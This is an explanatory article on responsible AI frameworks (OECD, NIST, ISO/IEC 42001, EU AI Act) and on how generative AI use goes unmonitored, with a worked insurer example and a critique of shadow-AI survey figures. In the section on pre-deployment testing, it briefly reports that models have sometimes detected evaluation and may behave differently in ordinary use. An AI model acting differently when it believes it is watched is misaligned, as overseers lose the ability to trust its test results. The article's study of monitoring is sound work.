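# Responsible AI frameworks and the risks of unmonitored generative AI use

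## What are responsible AI frameworks, and when is generative AI use unmonitored?

A responsible AI framework is a set of principles for building and using artificial intelligence, together with the roles, procedures and checks that should put those principles into effect. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many of them. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) reports more than 160 sets of ethical principles and describes a persistent gap between their abstract wording and the concrete guidance that organisations need.

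Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. The term covers chatbots, the most familiar example, as well as coding assistants, image generators and agents (programs in which a model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out).

Generative AI use is unmonitored when nobody responsible for its effects observes it well enough to notice a failure and act on it. A company that stores every conversation with its chatbot still isn't monitoring its use if no one reads the records, or if the people who read them have no authority to correct the system. Users who see every answer are also a weak safeguard unless they can tell false answers from true ones.

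### From principle to law

Turning a broad principle into an enforceable duty usually takes several steps, each more detailed than the last. Accountability is a convenient example.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. According to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, they are the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The five principles concern beneficial and inclusive outcomes, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Under the accountability principle, the organisations and individuals behind an AI system should keep its datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse its outputs and answer inquiries. The principle does not specify how much to trace or for how long, only that traceability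 should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". By May 2023, governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions that follow the principles, though this count shows how widely the principles have spread, not what effect they have had.

A risk management framework turns such principles into tasks for an organisation. The example here is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US federal agency for measurement and standards, and use of its framework is voluntary. The framework has four functions, with the details in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Suppose an insurer wants a language model to summarise claims for its staff:

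- Govern covers policies, lines of responsibility, training and an inventory of AI systems. The insurer names a person who answers for the claims tool and enters the tool in the inventory.
- Map covers context, including the system's purpose, the laws that apply, the limits of the model and the people it may affect. The insurer works out that a bad summary could cost money to claimants who never touch the tool. By this point it should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
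- Measure covers testing, both before deployment and regularly during operation. Staff compare a sample of summaries with the original files, and repeat the exercise every month.
- Manage covers the response: which risks to treat first, how to handle incidents, how someone can appeal or override an output, and when to withdraw the system.

Govern runs through the other three functions, and NIST intends the process to be iterative. The OECD's general call for traceability corresponds to fairly specific items in the framework, including the inventory, monitoring in production and a plan for monitoring after deployment. But NIST states that the actions are not a checklist. It also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two insurers could both follow the framework while one accepts ten times as many wrong summaries as the other.

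In July 2024 the agency added a companion document for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which applies the four functions to twelve risks that generative systems create or worsen. The main framework is under revision. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains that the White House, in July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Readers of newer federal documents will also meet "SI", for super intelligence, where older ones have "AI". President Trump ordered that change on 29 September 2026. It leaves existing legal definitions as they were for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

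A technical standard is more exact than a framework. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets those requirements. The certificate covers the organisation's processes and does not show that any particular model gives correct answers.

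Law is the last step, and the leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Jafari and colleagues call the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI governance. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the companies that supply and use them, with fines for breaches.

These frameworks borrow from one another. NIST, for example, adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and an ISO vocabulary standard. But they are not fully consistent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which ISO standards and the AI Act define an AI system differently. Certification therefore does not guarantee that an organisation complies with the law.

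### Who can see what

A provider develops a model or offers it as a service. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. A user operates the system, for example by typing a request. One company can fill more than one role. For example, a provider that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer. A cloud company may act as an intermediary by hosting the model. NIST uses the term "affected individuals" for people the system affects, who need not interact with it at all. In the insurer's case, these are the claimants.

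| Position | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, test results and the model's internals; requests and answers on its own servers, if it keeps them | The purpose behind a request; what people did with the answer |
| Deployer | The purpose, its own instructions to the model, complaints, and whatever its software logs | Training data, the model's internals, changes that the provider does not announce |
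| User | The request and the answer | Instructions that the deployer added; failures that other users met |
| Affected person | The resulting decision, letter or image | Most of what led to it, sometimes including the fact that a model took part |

The best recent account of these blind spots is a NIST publication by Rao and colleagues. They held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from companies, universities, civil society and federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Their material consists of notes on what practitioners find difficult, which is good evidence that a problem exists but doesn't show how common it is.

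Much of the difficulty they record arises because information is not passed along the chain. A provider does not learn how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. But activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids the deployer to share without consent, and a provider's privacy commitments to business customers can also block sharing. In the other direction, workshop participants complained that they could not see what third-party applications would do with their data.

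The parties also judge risk differently. NIST warns that a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer did not have in mind. Suppose the provider updates its model and the insurer's summaries begin to leave out a certain kind of exclusion clause. Neither company has enough information to find the fault alone, because the provider has never seen an insurance file and the insurer, which has received a few odd complaints, doesn't know about the update.

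In 2023, NIST said that all the parties share responsibility. That is a reasonable principle, but it does not settle who should do the monitoring. People at the 2025 workshops were still asking that question, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists the division of responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as a topic for future work.

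### Why testing before release is not enough

A payroll program accepts a fixed set of inputs and always gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can write down the right answers in advance and check each new version against them. Generative systems lack most of the properties that make this kind of testing possible.

Users can type anything, on any subject and in many languages, so a test set can cover only a small fraction of possible requests. In its generative AI document, NIST notes that even known risks are difficult to estimate given the range of uses, inputs and outputs. Testing is also hard because there is often no single right answer. A claim file, for example, has many acceptable summaries, and only someone who reads the file can tell a good summary from a bad one.

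A language model's outputs also vary. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and most systems make the selection partly at random, so a request that produced a sound answer once can produce a faulty one later. Suppose a request triggers a serious error once in 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent. A tester who tries it 100 times will see no error with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the tester needs roughly 3,000 runs of that one request. A deployer that handles 10,000 such requests a day will produce about ten errors daily.

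The errors are hard to spot because a summary that contains them reads much like an accurate one, whereas a payroll program that fails will often crash or print an absurd number. NIST calls false content that a system presents with confidence "confabulation". It describes this as a natural result of how the models work, because they approximate the statistical patterns of their training data, which can yield true or false statements. In NIST's example, a summary of patient records includes an invented detail that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

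Earlier test results can also become unreliable through drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. Providers replace and update models, sometimes while deployers are still getting used to the previous version. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of making sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. Even an unchanged model can become unreliable, because users start to ask different things or the facts change.

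Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model or system before its release, is still useful because it is the only kind of check that can stop a failure before anyone encounters it. Testers can also try dangerous requests under controlled conditions, but the results only show how the model or system behaves under those conditions. Rao and colleagues add that models have in some instances detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

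Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of how a system behaves, and how people use it, after release. It deals with real requests, usually without an answer key, and it finds a failure only once the failure has happened. Rao and colleagues divide it into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, such as speed and downtime
- human factors, meaning how people interact with the system
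- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and policies
- large-scale effects on people

The division is useful because "we monitor our AI" can mean any of these. A firm that tracks only response times and outages has operational monitoring, but the firm could go a year without learning that a tenth of the AI's answers were wrong.

### Three forms of unmonitored use

Staff use that the employer cannot see is called shadow AI, which means using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved. A claims handler at the insurer pastes a claimant's medical letter into a chatbot on a personal phone, then copies the summary into the file. The insurer has no record of this. The chatbot's provider may have one, but to the provider the handler looks like any private customer with a medical letter. Rao and colleagues point out that employees with access to authorised tools may still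 use personal accounts for certain queries, so supplying an approved tool does not necessarily end the practice. The kind of inventory NIST recommends will not help much here, since it can list only systems the organisation knows about.

An approved system that nobody measures after launch is a less obvious case of unmonitored use. The insurer tests a customer chatbot thoroughly and releases it in spring. In autumn the policy terms change, but the chatbot keeps quoting the old ones. The insurer could check the conversations, which are all on its own servers, but nobody has the job of reading them. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and some said it was unclear what to do about an anomaly once it was found. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute, because customers who believe a false answer have no reason to complain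 yet. One participant also expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy.

A provider may be unable to see how its model is used for two reasons. The first is that the model is open-weight, meaning the provider has published its parameters and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. One participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". For example, a clinic might download an open-weight model so that patient data never leaves the building. If the model has a dangerous flaw in how it handles drug doses, the provider will not find out from the clinic's use. The second reason is that the provider runs the model itself but keeps no records of requests, perhaps because a customer's contract forbids it.

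In this last form, the provider cannot see the use, but the clinic can still monitor it by competently logging and reviewing everything on its own server. If the clinic does not look either, the use is unmonitored. The problem is worse when the person running the model is the one misusing it. Participants gave the example of people who retrain an open model to produce sexual abuse images of children, and said that many organisations were not monitoring for this.

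Forms of unmonitored use can overlap. When an employee runs a downloaded model on a personal laptop to finish a work report, neither the employer nor the provider can monitor this use, and only the employee is in a position to notice a mistake.

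## What do the principles require of an organisation that runs a generative system?

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI and the standard ISO/IEC 42001 set out in detail what an organisation should do about principles such as accuracy and fairness. Both list many tasks but give hardly any numbers. An organisation that follows either of them still has to decide how many wrong answers are too many and who can switch the system off.

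### The NIST profile

A NIST profile applies the general framework to a particular setting or technology. The profile for generative AI covers twelve risks. NIST chose risks for which some evidence already existed in 2024 and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring.

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
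- Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm
- Data privacy: leaks and misuse of personal information, and correct guesses about it
- Environmental impacts of the computing that models need
- Harmful bias or homogenisation: worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform
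- Human-AI configuration: people trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it
- Information integrity: cheap mass production of misleading content
- Information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic sexual images of children
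- Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from third parties that nobody has vetted properly

The profile then lists 212 suggested actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each has a code. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under Govern 1.3, the part of the main framework that ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. Tags show which of the twelve risks an action addresses and what kind of work it belongs to, since advice for a developer may be irrelevant to a deployer. The following actions matter to most deployers ("GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI):

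- GV-1.3-002: "Establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them as part of the decision whether to deploy.
- GV-1.6-003: consider recording known issues, human oversight roles and the versions of underlying models in the inventory of AI systems.
- GV-6.2-007: review vendor contracts for a clear assignment of liability, including for changes such as drift, and request notice of serious incidents.
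- MS-2.5-003: "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs", both before deployment and during ongoing monitoring.
- MG-2.4-004: decide in advance what would justify switching a system off, given the organisation's risk tolerance, and revisit those criteria regularly.
- MG-4.3-002: keep procedures for recording and tracking errors, near-misses and negative impacts.

An organisation that follows this advice will have a launch threshold and a shutdown criterion, but it must find the content of both elsewhere.

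The coverage is also uneven. The profile's working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (where digital content came from and who changed it). About 70 actions are tagged for information integrity, and only 18 for confabulation. A company whose customers mainly need correct answers will therefore find less guidance on its largest risk than on tracing synthetic media. Even the action on staff overriding a system's output (MS-4.2-004) recommends checking whether the overrides relate to provenance. The suggested actions mention autonomous agents only once, in a list of security concerns, although many companies now use them.

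As of mid-2026, NIST had not revised the profile. Its web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the July 2024 edition and an April 2026 concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. The White House's instruction to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change applies to the main framework. If NIST extends that instruction to the profile, it will probably have to rewrite at least three of the twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

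### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

An organisation can pick from NIST's actions as it likes. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a routine that has to keep running, and an auditor can check whether it does. In the text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the requirements fill clauses 4 to 10. For an insurer, they would work roughly like this:

1. The insurer decides which parts of the business the management system covers and whose expectations it has to take into account (clause 4).
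2. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). According to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a training company's guide, they must also name who reports on how well the management system performs.
3. Staff assess the risks, choose how to treat them, assess each system's impact on people and set objectives (clause 6).
4. The insurer provides money, trained people and documentation (clause 7).
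5. It puts the plans into operation and carries out the risk and impact assessments there too (clause 8).
6. It measures the results, audits itself and puts the findings before senior management (clause 9).
7. When it finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it removes the cause so that the failure does not recur (clause 10).

Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?* counts 38 reference controls in nine groups in Annex A of the standard, and Annex B gives guidance on each. The organisation can match the level of control to the risk of each use. The clauses have the same structure as those in ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company certified to either can extend its existing audits and reviews.

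A certificate is evidence that an auditor examined this routine and found that it met the requirements. That is useful to a customer or business partner, because a company without an inventory, assigned roles or internal audits should not pass. But under the standard, as under NIST's framework, the organisation decides what error rate is acceptable.

The scope of a certificate can also be narrow. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, "organization" can refer to only the part of a larger body that the management system covers, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. An insurer could certify its claims department while its marketing department runs a chatbot outside the management system. Anyone who relies on a certificate should read the scope statement first.

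### One assistant, six principles

Suppose the insurer runs a customer-support assistant. It answers questions about cover, claims and renewals, using a provider's model and text retrieved from the insurer's policy documents. After a customer logs in, it can also read that customer's file. It handles 40,000 conversations a month, and in half of them it answers a question about cover.

The table sets out working rules for this assistant, based on six principles. The insurer is invented, and all the numbers are illustrative and don't come from any law, standard or real company. It lists owners by job title, but the insurer's register should name a person for each role.

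| Principle | Control | Measurement and limit | Owner | Record | Action over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers on cover come only from current policy documents and link to the clause | Staff check 400 random answers on cover a month; at most 8 (2%) materially wrong | Head of claims | Sampled answers, grades, document versions | Send questions on cover to staff; correct the wrong answers with customers; restart after a new sample passes |
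| Privacy | Login before any access to a file; masking of medical and bank details in logs | Scan of all answers, plus 500 test attempts a month to extract another customer's data; no disclosures | Privacy manager | Alerts, test results, data and customers involved | Cut access to files the same day; check whether the law requires notification |
| Fairness | Tests in every supported language before each update | 400 answers on cover per language group each quarter; error rates at most 3 percentage points apart | Head of customer service | Error rates by group; reasons for the choice of groups | Give the worse-served group direct access to staff; fix and retest |
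| Transparency | Notice at the start of each chat that the customer is using an AI system | Automatic check for the notice, with no omissions; quarterly survey of 200 customers, at least 90% aware | Head of digital services | Dated copies of the notice; survey results | Close the chat until the notice works; rewrite an unclear notice |
| Human oversight | A button for reaching a person; only staff can refuse a claim | Waiting time after each request; at least 95% within ten minutes | Contact-centre manager | Requests, waiting times, staff corrections | Run the assistant only when enough staff are on duty |
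| Accountability | One executive approves the launch and every change of model | Monthly comparison of approvals with the software log; no change without approval | Chief operating officer | Approvals, model versions, incidents, near-misses | Return to the last approved version; report to the board |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of data about AI, illustrates accountability with the example of a platform that names an owner for its recommendation system, defines harm thresholds and documents who can approve a release.

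Some of the actions depend on other companies. The insurer can return to an earlier version of the model only if the provider still offers it, which the contract should cover. The insurer also needs a fallback in case no acceptable version is available. NIST notes that a fallback may include manual processing, which here means having enough trained people to answer the telephone.

### Decisions the principles leave open

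At 20,000 answers on cover a month, the accuracy limit of 2% allows about 400 wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the kind of error. A wrong date for a renewal letter is a nuisance, but a customer who wrongly believes that her policy covers flooding may lose her savings. The insurer could set a separate, much lower limit for errors that cost customers money, though it would then need a larger sample to detect them.

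It also depends on the alternative. The assistant is an improvement if call-centre staff get 4% of the same questions wrong, but worse if they get only 0.5% wrong. The insurer can find out the staff's error rate only by grading a sample of their calls in the same way, which companies may be reluctant to do.

Chance affects the measurement as well. If the true error rate is 3%, a random sample of 400 answers will still contain eight errors or fewer about 15% of the time, and the assistant will pass. The insurer could instead demand 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, which would allow at most three errors in the sample. But an assistant with a true rate of only 1% would fail that test in more than half of all months. The insurer therefore has to choose between missing some bad months and shutting down a good system, or pay for a bigger sample.

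The graders also introduce error. If two experienced claims handlers disagree about one answer in twenty, their rate of disagreement is higher than the limit they are supposed to enforce. NIST recommends estimating measurement error and checking that each metric captures the concept it stands for (MS-2.13-001). Customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for accuracy, since a customer can be happy with an answer that wrongly promises cover.

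The fairness principle leaves even more undecided, starting with which groups to compare. The table compares languages because the insurer knows which language a customer writes in. The insurer may have no data on ethnicity or disability, and collecting that data would create a privacy problem. The customer files include age, but someone still has to define the age groups.

Small groups need their own samples. If a tenth of customers write in Polish, the monthly accuracy sample will contain only about 40 Polish answers. Even if none of them is wrong, the true error rate for Polish could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. The fairness check in the table therefore draws 400 answers from each group, even though this takes more staff time.

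The organisation also has to choose what to equalise. For business processes that sort people into categories, NIST suggests "general fairness metrics" and gives demographic parity and equal opportunity among its examples, but these can conflict. Suppose the assistant also sends simple claims to a fast payment queue. Of 1,000 English-speaking claimants, 500 have a claim that qualifies, and of 1,000 Polish-speaking claimants, 300 do. An assistant that makes no mistakes puts 50% of the English speakers and 30% of the Polish speakers in the queue. This satisfies equal opportunity, because everyone who qualifies gets in regardless of language, but not demographic parity, which requires the same percentage of each group. To reach 40% for both, the assistant would have to hold back 100 English speakers who qualify and let in 100 Polish speakers who do not. Equal opportunity seems the better choice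 here, but that could change if the rule for what counts as a simple claim were biased.

The baseline for judging harm is also unsettled. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about when a gap between groups amounts to harm. Its examples are cases where someone ends up worse off than with no AI system at all, because those are clearly harms. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of English answers and 6% of Polish answers wrong, and Polish speakers previously had no service in their language. They may be better off than before but still worse served than everyone else. This counts as a failure under the limit in the table because the insurer decided it should, not because the word "fairness" requires it.

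Transparency and human oversight also involve judgement. NIST advises organisations only to "consider" disclosure in relevant contexts, weighing the risk and the audience (MP-5.1-003). For oversight, the insurer might count how often staff correct the summaries the assistant writes when it hands over a conversation. A low count could mean that the summaries are good or that nobody reads them carefully. A training exercise using summaries with known errors would help to show which.

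The main difficulty with accountability is giving the responsible person enough authority. In *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations*, Joshi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing frameworks and held weekly discussions with industry experts. They found that many frameworks do not make clear who answers for implementation, monitoring and evaluation. Naming someone solves only part of this problem. If the head of claims is the named owner of the accuracy limit but needs the sales director's permission to take the assistant offline, the sales director decides whether the limit is enforced.

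### When one principle works against another

The six rules can also conflict. For example, staff need transcripts to check accuracy, but deleting them early better protects privacy. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar tension in training, where privacy laws favour collecting little data but accuracy often depends on having a lot.

Stanford HAI reports that techniques for improving one dimension of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". It bases this claim on three studies, which differ considerably in what they can show.

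In the most direct experiment, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. No method improved all four. For privacy they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can identify individual records. It improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, with accuracy falling by up to 33 percentage points. The fairness techniques worked only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance, and they reduced explainability and robustness throughout. To improve robustness, they trained on more varied images, which also raised explainability and accuracy, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness.

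Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their underlying data. They used four datasets, including brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and records of credit card fraud. On the Alzheimer's data, stronger differential privacy cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with little data fared worst, with a 21.4% rise in missed diagnoses. Two methods that use encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable, but they needed two to three times as much computing power.

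Only Cecchini and colleagues (2024) tested language models. They scored 11 of them from 0 to 1 on robustness, accuracy and avoidance of toxic output. GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91) and accuracy (0.67), while the much smaller Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxicity (0.98). Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B were robust but scored only 0.39 and 0.42 on avoiding toxicity. The best model therefore depends on the measure. We can't conclude from these results that improving one quality damages another, because the study compared finished models from different companies without modifying any of them. The models are also several generations old.

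"Consistently" is therefore too strong. The two experiments are good evidence that adding noise for privacy can substantially reduce accuracy, especially for groups with little data, but neither involved a generative system. In the robustness results, one method improved several things at once. For the insurer, which does not train its own model, the studies are mainly a reason to measure all six principles again whenever it changes something to improve one.

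Stanford HAI note that no shared framework exists for comparing such trade-offs. An organisation can still choose in an orderly way by testing several designs on the same questions. The figures below are again illustrative:

| Design | Wrong answers on cover | Disclosures in 500 attempts | Gap between language groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to customer files | 1.2% | 4 | 1.5 points |
| Access after login, with medical details masked | 1.7% | 0 | 2.1 points |
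| No access to files | 1.9% | 0 | 3.6 points |

One way to compare designs is to give each principle a weight and add up the scores. This is simple, but it allows a large enough gain in accuracy to offset four disclosures of personal data, and the result depends heavily on weights that few people could defend. A better method for most organisations is to set the limits first, discard every design that breaks one, and compare only the rest. For the insurer, full access breaks the privacy limit and no access breaks the fairness limit of 3 points, so only masking remains.

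If no design had passed, the insurer could have narrowed the assistant's task, spent more money or decided not to launch. Spending more is easy to overlook, but it can help. For example, the encryption methods that Wasif and colleagues tested partly resolved a conflict between privacy and fairness, but raised computing costs.

Masking still raises the error rate by half a percentage point compared with full access, which means about 100 more wrong answers a month. NIST recommends documenting trade-offs and decision processes even for risks within the organisation's tolerance (MG-1.3-001). The entry should give the number of extra wrong answers, the name of the executive who accepted it and the date of the next review.

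## How much generative AI use goes unmonitored?

Nobody knows what share of generative AI use goes unmonitored. Most available figures concern shadow AI and come from workers' reports of their own behaviour, managers' estimates of what their staff do, and activity records from company devices. The results range from 31% of junior staff in one survey to 93% of executives in another. Companies that sell AI or security products paid for many of the studies.

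### What workers report

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 who were working, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In most countries the sample matched the adult population on age, gender and region. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, paid for part of the research, though the university team ran it independently.

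The team asked employees how often they "intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools" in their work. The 58% counted as regular users include people who use AI only every few months. Some 31% use it weekly or daily, and 27% never do. The question also covers more than generative AI. Of the users, 73% named general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 45% named voice assistants such as Siri.

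Among employees who use AI at work, 44% had used it in ways that contravene policies or guidelines, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Excluding people who answered "rarely" lowers these figures to 31% and 42%. Since 73% of employees use AI at work, the 44% amounts to about 32% of all employees. Later writers tend to overlook this distinction. For example, *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the 44% as a share of all employees.

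These answers could understate misconduct, because people hesitate to admit it even in an anonymous survey. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 214 university teachers, used indirect questions because direct ones invite cautious answers where an institution's policy is unsettled. The answers could also overstate misconduct, since 19% of employees in the Melbourne survey did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and some of the others may have misremembered what it said. The answers also count a person who broke a rule once the same as one who uploads customer files every day.

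In 2024 Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot, and its subsidiary LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people, and the results are still cited. According to Canale and Soulis, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work and 78% of those users brought their own tools, which comes to about 59% of knowledge workers. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) instead gives the 78% as a share of all 31,000 people. Some employers allow workers to bring their own tools, so doing so is not necessarily a breach.

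PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations, published a more recent survey, *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). In April 2026, the pollster Wakefield Research questioned 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, all outside IT and at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. The UK figure was 63%, though only 250 people were surveyed there. PagerDuty's press release gives the overall result as two-thirds of office professionals, without mentioning that it covers only those who had used AI for work.

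### A ceiling from total use

Unapproved use cannot exceed total use, so surveys of total use provide a check on estimates of unapproved use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and its samples are large. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports 23,717 respondents for February. A separate national tracker produced a similar result in May 2026, finding that 45.2% of employed adults under 65 used generative AI for their jobs (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*).

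One well-known figure comes from a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 US employees by Cybernews, a security news site. It found that 59% used unapproved AI tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Among executives and senior managers, 93% did. But Gallup found that only 46% of US employees used AI at work at all in late 2025, so the Cybernews sample cannot represent the US workforce.

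Commercial surveys often recruit people who use AI more than most. Okta, which sells software that controls access to company systems, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) that 64% of knowledge workers use an AI tool at least daily, four times Gallup's figure for all employees. For IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, the pollster Censuswide surveyed only full-time office workers who were already familiar with AI tools. Results from such samples can describe office workers or AI users, but headlines usually apply them to everyone.

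Gallup's figure allows a rough estimate for the US. If 44% of AI users had broken a policy, as in the Melbourne survey, that would be 23% of all employees, or 35% at PagerDuty's rate of 66%. Neither rate comes from a representative sample of US workers, so the true figure could lie outside this range, but the range is a more sensible starting point than 59% or 66%.

The share of working time is smaller still. According to the tracker that Nordqvist describes, all generative AI use, approved or not, takes up 6.3% of US working hours. Time spent is a poor measure of the risk, though, because pasting a customer's file into a chatbot takes a few seconds.

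### What managers and device records add

Managers can report only what they have noticed or suspect. Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026) reports a survey of 500 UK managers, directors and executives, commissioned by Studio Graphene, a digital product design studio. Of those surveyed, 48% knew or suspected that employees in their organisation used unapproved AI tools. The figure was 54% at companies with more than 250 employees.

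One employee is enough for a manager to answer yes, so this result does not mean that half of employees use such tools. If one worker in twenty used them, a company of 250 would have about a dozen users. Most managers at larger companies who suspected no such use were therefore probably wrong. That would fit research on shadow IT, meaning technology the IT department has not approved. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate it.

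Other surveys of UK managers measure worry. Decision Marketing's *Shadow AI ‘out of control’ in marketing departments* reports a survey of more than 1,000 senior decision-makers by Turbotic, which sells automation software. In that survey, 51% of businesses feared that employees were feeding confidential data into unauthorised tools. Such fears could grow after a few news stories even if employees' behaviour did not change.

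A survey for SailPoint, which sells security software, addresses monitoring more directly because respondents described how well their own organisation could see what staff share. Think Digital Partners' *Two thirds of UK firms lack visibility over what staff share* (2026) gives the result in its title. But the title is too broad, because the 333 respondents were IT decision-makers at organisations with at least 7,500 employees, not at UK firms in general.

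Managers may also be describing their own habits. TrustedTech, a Microsoft reseller, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US. In the UK, 62% of senior leaders used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31% of junior employees, according to Compare the Cloud's *Senior leaders drive shadow AI risk, not junior employees, TrustedTech research finds*. Microsoft reported in October 2025 that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, a figure that CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026) repeats. Microsoft benefits if employers conclude that they should buy an approved tool.

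Device records do not depend on memory or honesty. Verizon, which sells network and security services, publishes an annual report on data breaches. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the latest edition as finding that 45% of employees regularly use AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not", and that 67% of users do so through non-corporate accounts. If both percentages concern the same users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through such an account. But Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the whole 45% as unapproved shadow AI.

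Even the 30% could overstate unapproved use, because some employers permit private accounts, or understate it, because records from company devices leave out phones and home computers. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used AI on personal devices to complete work. Canale and Soulis add that network monitoring does not cover laptops outside the corporate network or models that run locally.

Some security vendors, such as Akamai in *Nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security* (2026), report a share of activity instead of a share of people. A few heavy users can account for most of the activity, so the share of employees involved could be much smaller.

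Vendors also attribute findings to people they did not survey. Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, reports that 62% of Gen Z employees admit to hiding their AI use. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), Teramind surveyed 300 enterprise security leaders, so the figure reflects those leaders' answers rather than admissions by Gen Z employees.

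For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators, and those at 26 of them described shadow AI as common. The other operator credited its early blocking of unapproved tools, but that would not stop anyone from using them on a phone. One leader guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used shadow AI. The same leader's organisation had counted more than 1,300 alerts in a month from software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company, although an alert does not prove a leak.

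### Unapproved, hidden and unmonitored

An employee can use an unapproved tool openly, or hide the use of an approved one. Neither fact settles whether anyone responsible is watching. Four cases at the insurer from the earlier sections show how the categories come apart:

| Use | Unapproved? | Hidden? | Unmonitored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claims handler uses a private chatbot account on an office laptop; the security team reviews uploads and intervenes | Yes | No | No |
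| A handler presents a letter from the approved assistant as her own work; a colleague checks samples of the assistant's output | No | Yes | No |
| Customers use the approved chatbot; nobody reads the conversations | No | No | Yes |
| A handler pastes a medical letter into a chatbot on her phone and tells nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |

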